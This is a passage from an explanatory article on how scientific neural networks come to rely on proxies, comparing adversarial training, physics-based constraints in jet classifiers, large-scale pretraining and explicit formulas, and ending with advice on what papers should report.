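For example, suppose C and P are measurements that each average +1 in positive cases and −1 in negative ones, and an attacker can change the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5. If a network uses only C, the attacker can reduce the signal from 1 to 0.5 by changing C alone. If the network averages C and P, the attacker does best by changing both equally, which reduces the signal only to about 0.65. Adversarial training therefore rewards the network for also using the proxy, P.

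If the attacker can instead change every measurement by up to 0.5, the signal falls to 0.5 either way, and P offers no protection. But if P averages +3 and −3, the same attack removes only a sixth of its signal. A network trained this way is therefore especially likely to rely on a large, conspicuous proxy, such as a background or a hospital marker.

*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for networks that recognise some kinds of object from simple textures. These networks were more robust to attacks on those objects, but relying on texture made them worse at recognising the same objects in other renditions.

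Adversarial training can also reduce reliance on a proxy. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) showed that this can happen with attacks that can change each measurement only by a limited amount, provided the proxy is only moderately correlated with the label. It can happen even when the correlation is strong, if the relevant feature is easier to learn than the proxy. The analysis covers simple linear classifiers and artificial data, so it does not predict what a large network will do. A team that trains against attacks should therefore repeat its intervention tests afterwards, for example by swapping the backgrounds or markers and comparing the new network's response with the old one's.

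### Building in physical constraints

Constraining a network's design can prevent it from using certain features. If physicists know that rotating a jet should not affect its classification, they can build the network from operations that together produce the same output for every orientation. The network then cannot use orientation, whatever the training data contain. But the constraint does not exclude other features, so a classifier built this way could still use a stain that rotates with the sample.

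Konar, Ngairangbam and colleagues (2025), in *Stable and Interpretable Jet Physics with IRC-Safe Equivariant Feature Extraction*, tested a constraint called infrared and collinear safety. A quantity is safe in this sense if it hardly changes when a jet gains a particle with almost no momentum, or when one particle splits into two that travel in the same direction. Physicists need this property for many calculations from the theory of quarks and gluons. The safe networks describe a jet by

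G = Σ_i z_i H_i,

where z_i is particle i's share of the jet's momentum and H_i is the list of numbers that the network has computed for it. A particle with 0.1% of the momentum has a weight of only 0.001. If a network simply averaged over 50 particles, the same particle would have a weight of 0.02, as much as any other.

Konar and colleagues trained four types of network to distinguish quark jets from gluon jets, using 1.2 million simulated jets and ten random seeds for each type. They found the directions in which each network's internal values varied most, and tried to reproduce them with about 1,000 known jet quantities that are themselves safe. The last two columns of the table give the share of the variance these quantities explained.

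| Network | AUC on ordinary jets | Main direction explained | Second direction explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.8985 | 92% | 65% |
| Safe | 0.9000 | 92% | 88% |
| Safe, with rotations built in | 0.8988 | 93% | 87% |
| Safe, with rotations and shifts built in | 0.8992 | 97% | 89% |

The researchers then added one particle to each test jet. When the particle had 0.1% of the jet's momentum, the safe networks' performance hardly changed, while the unconstrained network did slightly worse. When it had 10%, the unconstrained network's AUC fell to nearly 0.5, the level of random guessing. The safe networks also did worse, but the performance of the one with the most symmetry built in fell least. A particle with 10% of the momentum changes a jet substantially, so the 0.1% test is closer to what the constraint is meant to guarantee.

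The AUCs on ordinary jets did not reveal this difference, because equal accuracy means only that networks make about the same number of mistakes. If two classifiers are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they agree in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Even two networks that always agree may use different features, if those features always occur together in the data.

When a constrained network is as accurate as an unconstrained one, researchers can conclude that the task does not require the excluded features, but the unconstrained network may still use them. Equal scores are expected in theory here because the best possible measure for separating quark and gluon jets is itself safe, but ordinary training does not force a network to find that measure.

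These constraints barely reduce accuracy, and *Equivariant, Safe and Sensitive* (2024) reports that earlier networks with similar constraints generally lost little. The loss can be larger when an excluded feature is useful. For example, Konar and colleagues expect that their unconstrained network would improve if it also received particle types. They left detector effects out of their simulation, so the constraints still need testing on more realistic data.

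### Symmetry or large-scale pretraining

Physicists can also leave a network unconstrained and train it on so many jets that it learns the regularities itself. *Explicit or Implicit?* (Bresó-Pla, Greif et al., 2026) compares the two approaches. Its example of a constrained network, L-GATr, has Lorentz symmetry built in, which means it respects the principle that the laws of physics are the same for observers moving at different constant speeds. OmniLearn lacks this constraint, but its developers pretrained it on about 100 million simulated jets before adapting it to particular tasks.

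One task was to correct simulated data for the distortions a detector introduces, and another was to distinguish two simulations of electron–proton collisions. The table compares versions of about the same size. For the correction task, it shows the distance between the corrected and true distributions, so lower numbers are better.

| Measure | L-GATr | OmniLearn | OmniLearn's design without pretraining |
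|---|---|---|---|
| Error in jet mass | 2.01 | 2.06 | 2.35 |
| Error in number of particles | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Error in jet mass after removing soft particles | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| AUC for the two simulations | 0.563 | 0.570 | 0.569 |

In a third task, weakly supervised anomaly detection, L-GATr and OmniLearn did equally well within the uncertainties, and both did much better than the network without pretraining. Neither approach was best overall.

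The correction results for L-GATr are from its best training runs. Retraining it with other seeds sometimes completely changed the ranking of the methods, whereas OmniLearn's results were stable. Bresó-Pla and colleagues cannot fully explain L-GATr's instability, but suspect that the loss has several good solutions that each get different quantities right. If they are right, L-GATr's training is underspecified even with Lorentz symmetry built into the model.

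L-GATr takes about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations to train. Adapting OmniLearn takes only 5.8 × 10¹⁶, but its pretraining took 1.2 × 10¹⁹, so it saves computation only after roughly 30 analyses. *Foundation model for particle collision data analysis* (2026) likewise justifies the computation used in pretraining by spreading it over many analyses. However, a slimmer version of L-GATr takes only 2.9 × 10¹⁶ operations to train, and its results were only slightly worse on most measures. OmniLearn would never save computation compared with this version, because adapting it takes twice as many operations.

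The two approaches differ more in what they guarantee than in their scores. Built-in symmetry excludes certain features, whereas pretraining only makes some features more likely. Pretraining can also introduce new proxies, as it did when CLIP learned to rely on text in pictures. Bresó-Pla and colleagues say it is unclear whether L-GATr and OmniLearn learn the same physics, and expect that finding out will be very difficult. If a scientific claim depends on excluding a particular feature, it is safer to build the exclusion in and then test the network for other proxies.

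### Replacing the network or testing its finding

An explicit formula shows everyone which quantities it uses. The networks of Konar and colleagues give an idea of the cost. In the network with the most symmetry, the main internal direction has an AUC of 0.873 on its own, compared with 0.899 for the whole network. A weighted sum of the 1,000 known quantities reproduces 97% of the variance in that direction. One of the simplest of these quantities is

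Σ_i Σ_j z_i z_j R_ij,

where R_ij is the angular distance between particles i and j. A physicist could replace the network with this sum and probably lose a little under three points of AUC. But the five most important terms carry only 11% of the total weight, so the full formula is hardly easier to understand than the network. A shorter one would probably lose more accuracy.

Researchers should test the formula on new measurements, including some outside the original range. A close fit to the network is not enough, because a formula that copies the network also copies its proxies. A formula fitted to the classifier from laboratory 1 would be "answer P". It would be no more accurate in laboratory 3 than the classifier, but a chemist could see immediately what was wrong.

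The most demanding option is to change the feature in real objects rather than in the network's input. Suppose a network's predictions suggest that a molecule's shape determines whether it binds to a protein. A chemist could make 20 molecules with the favourable shape and 20 with an unfavourable one, keeping their charges and weights as similar as possible. If 50% of the first group and 10% of the second bind, the difference is about three standard errors, and this evidence for the effect of shape doesn't depend on the network.

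Such experiments can take months, and their results may hold only for the kinds of molecule tested. Researchers in sciences such as astronomy often cannot do them at all. Astronomers can instead look for natural cases in which the suspected feature varies while the others stay much the same, although they can never be sure they have accounted for everything else.

### What a paper should report

The evidence a paper needs depends on its claim. Whatever the claim, researchers should choose the changes to test with help from people who know the instruments and the subject. Zhang and colleagues similarly call for robustness tests suited to each scientific field.

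- For prediction within a tested range, report the accuracy under every condition as well as the average, the tolerance, the spread across retrained copies, any known proxies, and how users can recognise a case outside the range.
- For suggesting experiments, report how many suggestions the experiments confirmed, how many randomly chosen candidates would have succeeded, and what happened when researchers tested a random sample of the rejects.
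- For measuring something that nobody can check directly, report the same evidence as for prediction, along with the effects of changing the relevant feature and the suspected proxies. Also explain why the relation between the feature and the label should hold in the cases without known answers.
- For a claim about the phenomenon, report which features the retrained networks rely on, which other features fit equally well, and the evidence from outside the networks that the chosen feature belongs to the phenomenon.

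The team whose classifier follows P can claim that the classifier predicts well in laboratories 1 and 2. The team should report accuracies of 95% in laboratories 1 and 2 and 50% in laboratory 3, and explain that laboratory 3 prepares its samples differently. It can also use the classifier to select probable positives in laboratory 1. About 95% of the selected cases will be positive, compared with 50% of randomly chosen cases and 5% of rejected cases. In laboratory 3, all three figures are 50%, so selecting cases with the classifier is no better than choosing them at random.

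The same classifier cannot support a measurement in cases that nobody can check, because its answers depend only on P. Retraining it on samples with randomly chosen preparation should produce a classifier that uses C. That classifier could support a measurement elsewhere if the team has good reason to expect C to keep its relation to the label. To claim that C helps produce the outcome, the team would have to change C in real samples and find that the outcome changes too.
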